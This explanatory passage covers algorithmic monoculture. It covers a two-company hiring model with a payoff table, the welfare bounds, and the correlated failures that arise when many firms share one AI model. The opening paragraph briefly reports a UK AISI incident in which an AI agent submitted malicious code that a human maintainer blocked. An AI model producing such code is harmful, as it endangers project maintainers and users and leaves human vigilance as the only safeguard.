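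In the UK AISI incident, a human maintainer of an open-source project refused to approve an agent's malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases because human vigilance was the only remaining safeguard. A company that keeps human review as its fallback therefore needs reviewers with enough time and practice to catch problems like these.

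### Should everyone use the best model?

The best algorithm for one company may not be the best for all companies together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall if everyone uses it, even without an outage or other shock.

In their model, companies hire one after another from the same applicants. Each can rely on its own human reviewers or on a more accurate algorithm available to all. A simplified version has two companies and three applicants, worth 100, 20 and 0 units to either company. Each company's reviewers rank the applicants correctly 80% of the time, and the algorithm does so 88% of the time. A wrong ranking is always the reverse of the correct one. A coin toss decides which company hires first. The table shows the average value of the person a company hires.

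| | Other company uses its own reviewers | Other company uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own reviewers | 54.8 | 52.1 |
| Company uses the algorithm | 60.1 | 54.0 |

Each company does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, they average 54.0, less than the 54.8 they would average if both kept their own reviewers. When the shared algorithm is wrong, the first company hires the worst applicant, the second hires the middle one, and nobody hires the best. With separate reviewers, the second company judges the applicants independently, so it may still hire the best one if the first company missed them.

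Combined value is highest, at 112.2 units, when only one company uses the algorithm. The other company then averages 52.1 units and would gain by adopting the algorithm too. Competition therefore pushes both companies towards the shared algorithm, even though a mix would produce better hires overall.

This result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better. In this example, sharing beats separate reviewers once the algorithm's accuracy passes about 90%. At 95%, two companies that shared it would average 57.5 units each. With the 88% algorithm, sharing loses the two companies only about 4% of the value they could get from the best mix. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on such losses in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves the question open for other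 markets.

There are further reasons to share the best model. Using a weaker one for variety gives worse results every day, while the protection may never be needed, and the weaker model may fail in all the same situations. Many users are more likely than a few to find a fault, and the developer can then fix it for everyone with one update. Employers in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation also did best with the latest models, despite the mistakes those models shared.

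A measure of overall welfare can hide who bears the losses. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether shared algorithms cause the same people to fail everywhere. In the hiring simulation, every employer rejected the same applicants when they all used one model in the same way.

Shared failures can also do more damage than the same number of separate ones. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, ten fail per year whether they share a model or use independent ones. With independent models, the number of failures in a year almost never exceeds 25. With a shared model, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other year. Human reviewers and rival suppliers could perhaps help 25 companies through a failure, but not a thousand at once. Each company faces the same 1% risk either way, so it has little reason to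 pay more for a less popular model, even if its choice would make the others safer.
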